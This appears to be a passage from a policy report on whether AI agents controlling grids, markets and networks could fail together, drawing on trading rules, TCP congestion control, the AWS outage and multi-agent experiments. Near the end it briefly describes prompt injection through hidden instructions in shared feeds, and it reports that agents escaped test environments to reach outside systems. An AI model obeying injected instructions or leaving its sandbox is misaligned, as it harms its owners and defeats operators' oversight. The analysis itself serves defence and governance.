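In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the exchange, including orders from customers who trade through the broker's connection. The broker's controls must block orders that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker chooses the limits. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

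The rule had applied for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its order router. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The router, SMARS, split each incoming order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues until the whole order was filled. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted completed trades and stopped once an order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did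 not retest Power Peg. The new code also reused the flag that had formerly switched Power Peg on.

When customers' orders arrived with that flag on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders with nothing to stop it. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold, and it lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so the error also changed the prices other investors paid and received.

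While trying to find the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight lacked several ordinary controls. It had no check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block further orders. The main monitoring tool depended on a person watching it, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

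Knight assessed itself against the market access rule in 2011 and decided that it complied. Its staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS failed. That October, leftover test data caused a loss of nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed that fault without looking for similar ones. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate which, through a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. This made the certificate defective, but correct wording would not have made it better evidence about the router.

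The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was much larger and was surely the stronger warning to other brokers.

An automatic capital limit for the whole firm, which the rule already required, could have cut Knight's losses sharply. It might not have affected the flash crash, because the seller presumably intended its orders and could have been within its limits. The rule requires each broker to check orders against its own thresholds, but it doesn't require anyone to work out what several brokers' algorithms would do together.

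### European rules for trading algorithms

The European Union also requires firms to test their algorithms before using them. The European Commission's RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016*, 2016) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and its RTS 7 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, 2017) applies to exchanges and other trading venues.

Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from its live trading systems. The firm may build that environment itself or use one from a venue or a software supplier. The firm must establish that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working effectively in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off in those conditions if necessary.

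The firm must also run a conformance test to check that the algorithm interacts properly with the trading venue's system for matching buyers and sellers and processes the venue's data correctly. The firm runs the test when it joins the venue, before it deploys or materially updates an algorithm, and if the venue materially changes its systems. An algorithm with a dangerous trading strategy can still pass if it handles orders and data correctly, as the selling program of May 2010 very likely would have.

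A person designated by senior management then authorises the deployment. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm limits how many financial instruments and venues it may trade on, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. The European Commission intends these limits to be cautious and expects closer monitoring at this stage, even for an algorithm that has already worked well on another venue. This cautious deployment is probably the feature of the European rules that would transfer most easily to AI agents, because it limits the damage from faults that the tests missed.

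The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the published version of RTS 6, requires the firm to assess itself each year and write a validation report covering its trading systems and algorithms. The firm must also test whether its systems can withstand heavier order flows or market stress. Its internal auditors, if it has any, audit the report, and senior managers approve it. The self-assessment form from the Dutch regulator, the AFM, covers RTS 6 article by article, with ratings of good, pass, insufficient and not applicable. Knight's experience is a reason for caution about such self-assessments, since its own reviews had found its controls satisfactory.

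RTS 6 requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can withdraw some or all of its orders when necessary. Compliance staff must be able to reach the people who operate it at all times. To use it, the firm must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. This should prevent the difficulty Knight's staff had on the morning of its failure, when they could not quickly tell where the growing positions were coming from.

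Trading venues also have duties under RTS 7. Its articles, as listed by the regulatory information service Better Regulation, cover due diligence on members, conformance testing, controls before and after trades, and mechanisms to manage volatility. The best-known such mechanism is the trading halt, in which a venue suspends trading after a sharp price movement. Because a halt stops all algorithms without anyone first identifying the one at fault, it is one of the few measures in these rules that address what algorithms do collectively.

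Venues must also give members a way to test whether their algorithms would contribute to disorderly trading. But a venue may accept a member's declaration that it has done this testing and need not check that the testing was adequate. The venue therefore confirms that an algorithm can communicate with its systems but relies on the member's assurance about how the algorithm will behave.

### Whether the rules cover AI agents

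RTS 6 is worded broadly enough to include AI agents that trade. The European Commission intended it to cover any system a firm uses to execute or manage orders, whether built in-house or bought. An agent that places orders on an exchange therefore seems to need the same tests as any other trading algorithm. The testing requirements do not apply if an agent only recommends trades and a person carries them out manually. This distinction is close to the idea of control authority. This interpretation is inferred from the text, not taken from a regulator's ruling on agents.

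A trading firm remains fully responsible for software it buys, and must know enough about it and have enough documentation to fulfil its duties. This requirement would be hard to meet for a firm that rents access to a large AI model, because the firm may know little about the model's training and the developer may be unable to explain a particular decision. The firm can still test the agent's behaviour, limit its orders and keep the ability to cancel them.

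In the United States, the market access rule applies to orders regardless of their origin, so a broker has to run the same checks on an agent's orders as on a person's. These checks would catch an agent that tried to buy a thousand times too many shares, but not ten thousand customers' agents that read the same news and sold the same stock at once, if each stayed within its customer's limit.

Neither set of rules covers agents that make payments. An agent that orders groceries with its owner's bank card, for example, is not trading on a securities market. Banks must decide under other rules whether to admit such agents, and some banks in Britain block them.

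### The congestion collapse of 1986

The internet has no equivalent of a broker that checks traffic before it enters. Computers send data in small packets, and the receiving computer returns an acknowledgement for those that arrive. Software on each computer manages this exchange by following a set of rules called the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). If an acknowledgement does not arrive in time, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again.

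The internet had about 10,000 users in 1986, according to *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a history by ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network. That October, it suffered the first of a series of congestion collapses. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

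The timers that governed resending were a large part of the cause. As a network fills up, packets wait longer in queues, and both the average round-trip time and its variation grow roughly in proportion to

1 / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the load as a fraction of capacity. This factor is 2 at half load, 4 at three-quarters and 10 at nine-tenths. The TCP specification suggested timer settings that could adapt to loads of at most 30 percent. Above that, senders treated delayed packets as lost and sent duplicates, which lengthened the queues and delayed more packets.

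Each computer's behavior would have been sensible on a lightly used network. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) describes the resulting collapse as a stable condition, which could persist because unnecessary copies of packets occupied the links and kept useful traffic to a small fraction of normal.

### Why backing off protects everyone

Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels rewrote parts of the TCP software in Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system. They made the retransmission timer account for variation in delay, and they made the sender wait longer after each failed attempt. They also introduced "slow start", in which a new connection begins with one packet and roughly doubles the number in each round trip. In a trial over a path that could carry 20 kilobytes per second, connections with slow start achieved 16 kilobytes per second, while those without it achieved only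 7 because they sent almost everything at least twice.

The best-known change is additive increase and multiplicative decrease. It controls the congestion window, w, which is the number of packets a sender may have in transit without an acknowledgement:

no loss: w → w + 1 in each round trip

loss: w → w / 2

Jacobson treated a lost packet as a sign of congestion because most paths lost fewer than 1 percent of packets to physical damage. A sender could therefore detect congestion without any message from the network or other senders.

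Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 23 packets per round trip, and both lose a packet whenever their total reaches 24. Sender A starts with a much larger share.

| Moment | Sender A | Sender B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link overloads | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Both halve | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Six round trips later | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Both halve | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Six round trips later | 14 | 10 | 24 |
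| Both halve | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Adding one packet to each window leaves the gap between the senders unchanged, and halving both windows at each overload halves it. Three overloads therefore reduce the gap from 16 packets to 2, although neither sender has information about the other. Like an inverter with a droop response, each sender reduces its output instead of stopping. The increase is slow because senders can fill a network much faster than the network can clear its queues. Jacobson rejected a multiplicative increase because it would overshoot and make the traffic oscillate wildly.

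If sender A ignored the losses and kept sending 20 packets, B could never send more than 3 without overloading the link. The damage can be worse on a longer path. Floyd describes a simulation in which three TCP connections shared a link with one sender that never slowed down. That sender's packets then had to cross a second link with about 9 percent of the shared link's capacity, so the network dropped most of them after they had crossed the shared link. All figures in the table are percentages of the shared link's capacity.

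| Sent by the unresponsive sender | Delivered for that sender | Delivered for the three TCP connections | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 26.3 | 8.4 | 64.5 | 72.8 |
| 65.7 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 36.8 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

The unresponsive sender gained nothing by sending fifteen times as much, and the link's useful traffic fell by almost nine-tenths. On a path without the narrow second link, though, an aggressive sender could benefit by taking capacity from the others. Floyd warned that suppliers might advertise a "faster TCP" and start an arms race that would return the internet to chronic congestion. Browsers could also take capacity from others by opening many connections at once, and a web standard of the time advised them to open no more than two to any server.

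In Floyd's view, a few connections that evade congestion control pose little risk to the internet as a whole. The danger, as with inverters, comes when many computers do so together.

### How engineers judge a new congestion control method

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, reviews proposals for new congestion control methods. Its 2025 criteria, set out in Duke and Fairhurst's *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, are far more detailed than Floyd's principles. They begin with the case in which every connection on a congested link uses the new method. The method should avoid long queues and heavy packet loss. Under persistent congestion, it should either stop sending or slow to one packet per round trip and then wait longer and longer between packets.

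In 2016, Google contributed BBR, a method for controlling how fast computers send data, to the Linux operating system. In experiments published a year later, researchers found that when several connections using this first version shared a link with a small buffer (the memory that holds waiting packets), they caused sustained packet loss. Later versions corrected the fault.

The reviewers then consider how the new method behaves alongside established ones. They must assess whether it could starve other connections of capacity, and how much delay and packet loss it causes them. They also consider different kinds of network, including wireless links and paths that change suddenly, and connections that switch to a new path at about the same time. Each specification must include a statement of whether the IETF considers the method safe for the internet and where it advises against using it. This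 advice serves much the same purpose as an operational design domain.

The criteria set almost no numerical passing scores. Reviewers weigh the evidence and decide by consensus. This suits a network whose conditions keep changing, but it makes the outcome harder to predict than that of a laboratory test. Methods without evidence from use across the internet must normally be classed as "experimental". Developers should not make an experimental method the default, and should use it only where they are measuring its effects and can switch it off.

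Developers can still release a method without review, and Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that IETF publication does not control deployment. Researchers described CUBIC in 2008, and it became the default in Linux and carried a significant share of TCP connections before anyone submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015. It became a proposed standard only in 2023. BBR is also widely used at Google and elsewhere, although its specification is still a draft.

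Network operators have some control over disruptive traffic. Some network equipment acts as a circuit breaker, detecting excessive congestion and slowing or ending the connections responsible. An engineer proposed in 1984 that the network should disconnect computers that ignored its signals, but Floyd still listed this as a subject for research in 2000.

Voluntary compliance with congestion control has worked reasonably well, probably because most people use whatever method comes with their operating system. A few developers can therefore put good behaviour into a very large number of computers, but a bad default could spread just as widely. Most AI agents likewise run on models from a small number of companies, which would make voluntary criteria for agents easier to spread and a shared mistake more serious.

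### The two models compared

| | Financial markets | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The trading firm, using the venue's systems for conformance tests. In the US, the broker also checks orders. | The method's developers, preferably with independent teams. IETF reviewers judge the evidence. |
| When | In the EU, before deployment and material updates, with a yearly self-assessment. In the US, the broker checks orders before they reach the exchange and reviews its controls yearly. | Ideally before wide release, but often after it. |
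| Against what | The venue's systems, stressed market conditions and limits that the firm or broker sets. | Other connections using the same method, established methods and many network conditions, with almost no fixed pass marks. |
| Who can cut a participant off | The firm, its broker or the venue. | An individual network operator, on its own network. |

Markets have stronger means of enforcement than the internet does. A venue can refuse a firm that has not completed its conformance test, and a broker can stop an order before it does harm. But the testing mostly examines one firm's algorithms at a time, so every participant in the flash crash could have passed. The IETF's reviewers do examine what happens when many copies of a method share a link, but they cannot keep a method off the internet if they find that it causes problems. An operator of a grid or a telephone network can already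 refuse connections, so it could require a similar test of how many copies of an agent behave together before connecting one.

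## Assessing whether AI agents would fail together

Before writing any rule for AI agents, an infrastructure operator needs to know whether they could do harm together. This means finding out what the agents share, what event could make them all react, and how large the combined effect could become before anyone could stop it. German engineers could answer all three questions by 2011 for solar inverters with the 50.2-hertz limit, but the answers are much less certain for AI agents.

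### What agents share and how quickly harm could grow

Agents with different owners can still have much in common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, notes that agents built on the same AI model share its limitations. Different models can also be alike, because developers use similar designs and training methods and overlapping training data. Agents may also share things outside the model. The table gives an illustrative event for each.

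| What the agents share | An event that could affect all of them at once |
|---|---|
| AI model | An unusual alarm message that the model misreads |
| Supplier | A faulty update, or an attacker inside the supplier's systems |
| Prompt (standing instructions) | An emergency in which an instruction written for normal days is wrong |
| Data feed | A price or weather forecast that is wrong, late or in a new format |
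| Tools | An error in a shared function, such as one that converts kilowatts to megawatts |
| Hosting | A data-centre outage that stops every agent, followed by a simultaneous restart |

An operator may struggle to fill in such a table for its own system. A factory's agent might come from one company, run on a second company's model and sit in a third company's data centre, while the operator deals only with the factory. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a second report that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, published in August 2026. It notes that an organisation cannot see which models other participants use unless a shared agreement makes them disclose it.

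The size of the harm depends on how much each agent controls. Suppose 300 agents each run a two-megawatt battery and all follow the same price forecast. One battery switching from full discharge to full charge changes the balance of supply and demand by four megawatts, which hardly matters. If all 300 switch at once, the change is 1,200 megawatts, more than the output of a large nuclear reactor.

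The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the batteries switch within ten seconds, only automatic reserves can respond. If they spread the change over half an hour, demand rises by 40 megawatts a minute and the operator has time to start other power stations.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Agents may make the same mistakes even when they run on different companies' models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of large language models, the kind of AI model behind most current agents, using their multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer far more often than if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers.

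| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Both chose the same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Reid and colleagues attribute the 60 percent figure to more than 350 models, but it comes from the 71 on Helm.

Buying models from a second supplier seems to reduce shared errors only a little. On Helm, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by over 5 points when one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate. The most accurate models, which operators would presumably prefer, are therefore the most likely to share their remaining errors.

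A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

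These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are tempting enough that people answering independently would choose them too, so random guessing is a low standard of comparison. The figures also cover only cases in which both models fail, which may be rare. And exam questions are very different from decisions about a power transformer, so the results may not carry over.

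Having a second AI model check the first is a common safeguard, but research by Kim and colleagues casts doubt on it. When they used one model to grade others, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### How agents can do harm by interacting

Reid and colleagues describe several ways in which agents from different organisations can fail together. Two agents may interpret a word such as "deadline" differently. An error or a malicious instruction may spread from one agent to the next. Agents may also exhaust a shared resource, such as the water in a reservoir or the capacity of a transmission line, because each takes what its own task requires. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that compete for computing power. In GovSim,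 a set of simulations that Reid and colleagues cite, language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a renewable resource, such as a fishery, although a sustainable strategy was available.

The failure closest to the inverter problem is what the source calls "destabilising dynamics", in which many agents respond to one signal in the same way and their response creates the next signal. The source's example is a market for household electricity contracts in which agents shop on behalf of customers. It gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

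1. Three retailers, A, B and C, each serve 300,000 households at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Every household has an agent that checks one comparison website each night and switches if it finds a lower price.
2. A cuts its price to 29 cents. That night 600,000 agents switch to A.
3. A has bought enough electricity in advance for 300,000 households and must buy the rest at short notice. It raises its price to 34 cents.
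4. B and C still charge 30 cents, and the website lists B first. All 900,000 agents switch to B, which now has the same problem and raises its price to 35 cents.
5. The agents move on to C, which raises its price to 36 cents. A is now the cheapest again, at 34 cents, and the agents return to it.

Every agent has done what its owner wanted each night, yet the households end up paying more than they did at the start. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the switch, and monitoring the whole market with automatic pauses. A retailer could do neither alone, since it sees only its own customers.

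This loop would hurt retailers and customers but not the grid, because a household uses the same amount of electricity whoever sells it. Agents that controlled batteries or car chargers, however, would change the flow of power on the grid each time the signal changed.

### Experiments with groups of agents

The 2026 experiments with groups of agents ran in simulations, not on live grids, networks or markets. Some used real language models, and others replaced the models with equations.

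*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of 16 agents, each with one computing job and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In one test, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and received an accurate report of the previous round's traffic. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight that remained went back to A. Every agent drew the same conclusion from the report. Without it, rejected agents mostly tried A again and the groups finished sooner.

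In a harder test, A had broken down and recovered. Nine agents had one round left, and each received a correct record showing that A was working again. Together they could complete at most eight jobs, six on A and two on B. Two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models sent all or nearly all their requests to A and completed about six jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and completed fewer than five.

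The researchers then added a random number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

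The last two columns use the same set of prompts, distributed differently among the groups. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of requests that went to A was also nearly the same in both. Testing agents one at a time would therefore not have distinguished a fleet that wasted capacity from one that used it well. Germany's staggered switch-off values worked on the same principle.

Giving Claude Haiku random numbers alone had no effect, and it always chose A. When the prompt also included a rule assigning each number to a server, it completed 7.46 jobs on average. An operator that wants agents to spread out should probably give them a rule rather than rely on differences between them.

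Crowding did no harm when there was enough room or time. If every agent chooses A, the number of jobs lost is

loss = min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

where n is the number of jobs waiting, a and b are the capacities of the two servers, and h is the number of rounds left. With nine jobs and one round, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With a second round it is 9 − 9 = 0, because A alone can finish the work. Claude Haiku's results matched the formula exactly. For a hazard assessment, this means that the same fleet may be harmless on a system with spare capacity and harmful on one that is nearly full.

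Agents can also improve a shared system by acting alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for a single asset in which language models traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. The price followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of language models rose. But the researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments each round, all of which put the asset's value 25 to 30 percent below what the agents' own data showed. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders.

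The test was severe because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so it resembled an attack on a shared data feed more than an ordinary rumour. The researchers repeated each condition only three times. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike and that having the same supplier made no significant difference. Seven models are too few to rule out the small supplier effect that Kim and colleagues measured.

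Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modelled AI agents that manage savings for a large number of clients, using equations in place of language models. At the current concentration of suppliers, the agents' opinions were about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients they served. Perfectly diverse suppliers would have raised this only to the equivalent of 3.5 investors. Spreading clients across more suppliers barely reduced the worst market-wide selling. This selling came mainly from automatic rules that cut risk when prices fell or became volatile. Varying the rules' thresholds, spreading trades over several days and adding a circuit breaker reduced it by 63 percent.

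This is the closest parallel to the German retrofit, but it depends on how the model works. In Kohli's equations, opinions mostly move money between shares, so a wider range of opinions could hardly have affected the market as a whole.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete for a limited resource, such as charging points for electric cars. The baseline was a group of agents that made independent random choices, with odds already matched to the resource's capacity. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, groups of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the baseline did. When it could serve more than half, they did better than the baseline. Johnson concludes that a city with seven cars and two charging points should use identical, cheap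 software. The experiment does not support this advice, because identical agents on a real system would not choose independently or have odds matched to the capacity. The finding about spare capacity is more useful, and it agrees with the results of Ezaki and colleagues.

The closest evidence on energy comes from simulations of home batteries with ordinary control software. In *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), batteries that followed fixed hourly prices sometimes all charged or discharged at full power, creating new peaks in national demand. When the simulation let their charging raise the price, the batteries spread out their charging, and demand became flatter than without them.

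### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automated systems have already brought down shared infrastructure by interacting badly. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, disrupted services in its Northern Virginia data centres for more than 14 hours. No AI agent caused the failure, which AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces to a hidden defect in ordinary automation.

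The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS updates these addresses automatically with two programs. The Planner regularly draws up a new list of addresses, and three copies of the Enactor put the lists into effect. The copies work independently in separate locations so that the service can survive the loss of one.

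Late on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones. Relying on its outdated check, the slow Enactor overwrote the newer list with its old one, which the second Enactor then deleted in its clean-up. The deletion left DynamoDB's main address blank and the system in a state that none of the Enactors could repair.

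From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, computers could not open new connections to DynamoDB. Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but by then the failure had spread to the system that starts new virtual computers for customers. This system keeps a temporary lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. Leases had been expiring for more than two hours, and when DynamoDB returned, the system had so many to renew that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and the repeated attempts had much the same effect as the duplicate packets on the internet of 1986. The engineers had no established procedure for it, but they limited incoming work and restarted machines, and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

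New virtual computers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Another automatic system, which checks the health of the equipment that distributes traffic, tested some of them before they were properly connected. It marked working equipment as failed, removed it from service, and put it back when the next check succeeded. The constant changes overloaded the checking system, and as a result still more capacity was automatically removed. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic removal. The last of the main disruptions ended at 2:20 p.m.

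AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect. It also decided to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove at one time. That limit would help even against unforeseen faults, because it restricts the total effect of the automation whatever the cause. An operator could limit a fleet of AI agents in the same way.

Vendors have used the AWS outage as a warning about agents. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion article by an executive at the network-equipment company Cisco, describes a hypothetical case in which three agents bring down a database in two minutes through individually reasonable decisions. The article overstates the parallel by presenting the outage as two systems that were both working correctly, since AWS itself describes a defect. The outage does show that backup copies of one program can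 cause a failure together, and that recovery can be more dangerous than the original fault when every machine attempts it at once.

### How well the comparison with inverters holds

No published source seems to fully compare AI agents with inverters. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) comes close when it discusses agents that control buildings. Each command an agent carries out may use up some of the spare capacity on the local power line and leave less for the next agent, so approving commands one at a time can start a race to use the capacity first. By inference from the German case, an operator should compare its reserves with the combined response of a fleet of agents, and staggered settings could protect a grid from agents too.

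AI agents closely resemble inverters in the basic mechanism by which they could fail together. Like inverters, agents can share a design and receive the same signal at the same moment, and their combined response can grow too quickly for people to intervene.

Agents differ from inverters in how they decide what to do. An inverter follows a fixed control law, so an engineer can calculate its output at 50.3 hertz. An agent interprets language, and its response can depend on details that no engineer would expect to matter. In one of Ezaki and colleagues' tests, agents had to decide whether to try a server that might have recovered. Agents running Claude Haiku tried it 1.4 percent of the time when they received a compact status report, and 99.3 percent of the time when the same capacity figures came in a longer layout with clearer time labels. A supplier could therefore change the behaviour of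 every agent using a data feed just by reformatting it.

Attackers can also mislead agents by hiding instructions in documents or web pages, a technique called prompt injection. An agent may follow these instructions as if they came from its owner. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 such attempts in 72 hours on a social network for AI agents. One document with hidden instructions in a shared feed could reach a fleet of agents at a time the attacker chose, whereas an inverter's control law responds to voltage and frequency, which are hard to falsify across a whole region.

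An essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, stresses another difference, which is that an agent can respond differently to the same input. This makes a single test less informative. It might also make a fleet safer, because agents that vary at random are less likely to act in unison, but the experiments suggest that this effect is unreliable. Ezaki and colleagues examined 72 versions of their final-round test, and in 38 of them the agents' choices did not vary at all.

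Finally, a supplier can change an agent remotely. Most of the German inverters needed a visit from an electrician, whereas a supplier could correct a whole fleet of agents in an afternoon, or introduce a fault just as quickly. The limits on an agent's control authority may also be less secure than those set by an inverter's wiring. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had left test environments and reached outside systems.

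Most of these differences make agents harder to certify than inverters, and none removes the danger of a common response. The inverter rules are therefore a reasonable minimum for agents, but may not be sufficient.

### Whether diversity and slow uses make mass failure unlikely

There is a good case that concern about AI agents failing together is premature. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another, and that customer-facing agents mostly have narrow tasks and strict limits. In power systems, most documented agents write studies or advise staff. A planner who receives a bad report has days to notice the error, and different utilities buy different products. None of the experiments above records AI agents failing together on live infrastructure.

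Shared systems can also correct crowding by themselves. The home batteries spread out their charging once it raised the price. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a simulation of a freight market, found that language models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day. Whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's prices, capacities and ratings, not on which models took part.

Diversity is the weakest part of this case. In Ezaki and colleagues' test, models from OpenAI and Anthropic crowded onto the same server, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies made some of the same errors. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models made much more similar choices than people did and were comparatively poor at choosing differently when that was useful. Agents built on different models could still rely on the same forecast,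 or stop working if a data centre they share fails.

Price feedback works only where prices change quickly enough and reflect local conditions. A national price can be low while a street's transformer is close to its limit. *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks in the local grid* (2026) examines this problem. No market price changes fast enough to help in the first seconds after a fault.

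The argument that agents are used slowly and only to advise people is much stronger, and it is probably decisive for agents that can only read data and draft reports. But it holds only while agents are used that way. Telstra, an Australian telephone company, has tested agents that detect an unplanned outage and move critical network software to working equipment without waiting for a person, and the dispatch agent in Xinchang has apparently sent commands to hydropower stations. An operator that assessed its agents only when they were advisers would need to assess them again before giving them control.

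Waiting for a real accident to settle the argument could be expensive. SIPRI warns that adding safety measures after a technology has spread is often costly and cumbersome, as the German retrofit was. A hazard assessment costs much less than adding those measures later.

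## Choosing which agents need a certificate and what behaviour to require

An operator that suspects agents could fail together must decide which ones to examine before they connect. Certifying every agent would be slow and mostly pointless, because an agent that only drafts planning reports, for example, cannot move any power. But exempting every small agent would repeat the mistake German and American engineers made with small generators.

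### Four possible triggers

An operator could decide which agents need a certificate based on each agent's control authority, the size of its possible effect, the speed and reversibility of its actions, or the number of agents that share its design. Each of these criteria, used alone, misses some agents that matter.

| Trigger | Question for the applicant | An agent it catches | An agent it misses |
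|---|---|---|---|
| Control authority | Which commands can the agent carry out without a person's approval? | One that opens switches at a substation | A forecasting tool whose advice every dispatcher follows |
| Size of effect | How many megawatts can this agent move? | One that runs a 200-megawatt battery | One that runs a 5-kilowatt home battery |
| Speed and reversibility | How soon does a command take effect, and can anyone undo it? | One that can cut off a factory in mid-process | One of 100,000 car chargers that each start gently and stop on request |
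| Shared design | How many other agents have the same model, prompt, supplier or data feed? | One of 200,000 identical home-battery agents | A one-off agent that runs a large power station |

The best first filter is whether an agent can control a system directly, because an agent that can't is able to act only as fast as the people it advises. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, makes a similar distinction for AI used with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies suggest that staff handle an AI system's recommendations through their normal process for approving changes. They urge more caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

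Someone who approves hundreds of an agent's suggestions a night may stop reading them. An operator should therefore treat an action as approved only if the person had the time and information to refuse it.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility. Reversibility is hard to judge by looking at one action alone. A second command to a battery can cancel the first almost at once, but if thousands of such commands have already lowered the grid's frequency so far that relays cut off customers, cancelling the commands does not reconnect those customers.

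The four triggers work better together. An operator could apply them in this order:

1. An agent with no control authority needs no certificate, but the operator records which models and forecasts its staff rely on.
2. An agent needs its own certificate if its worst single command could injure someone, damage equipment or move more than a set amount of power.
3. For all other agents, the operator adds up the power that the whole fleet could move before staff could react. If the total exceeds a set share of the reserve, the design needs a certificate and every copy must conform to it.
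4. The remaining agents only register, so that the operator can see when a fleet has grown large enough to need a certificate.

### Autonomy levels and autonomy certificates

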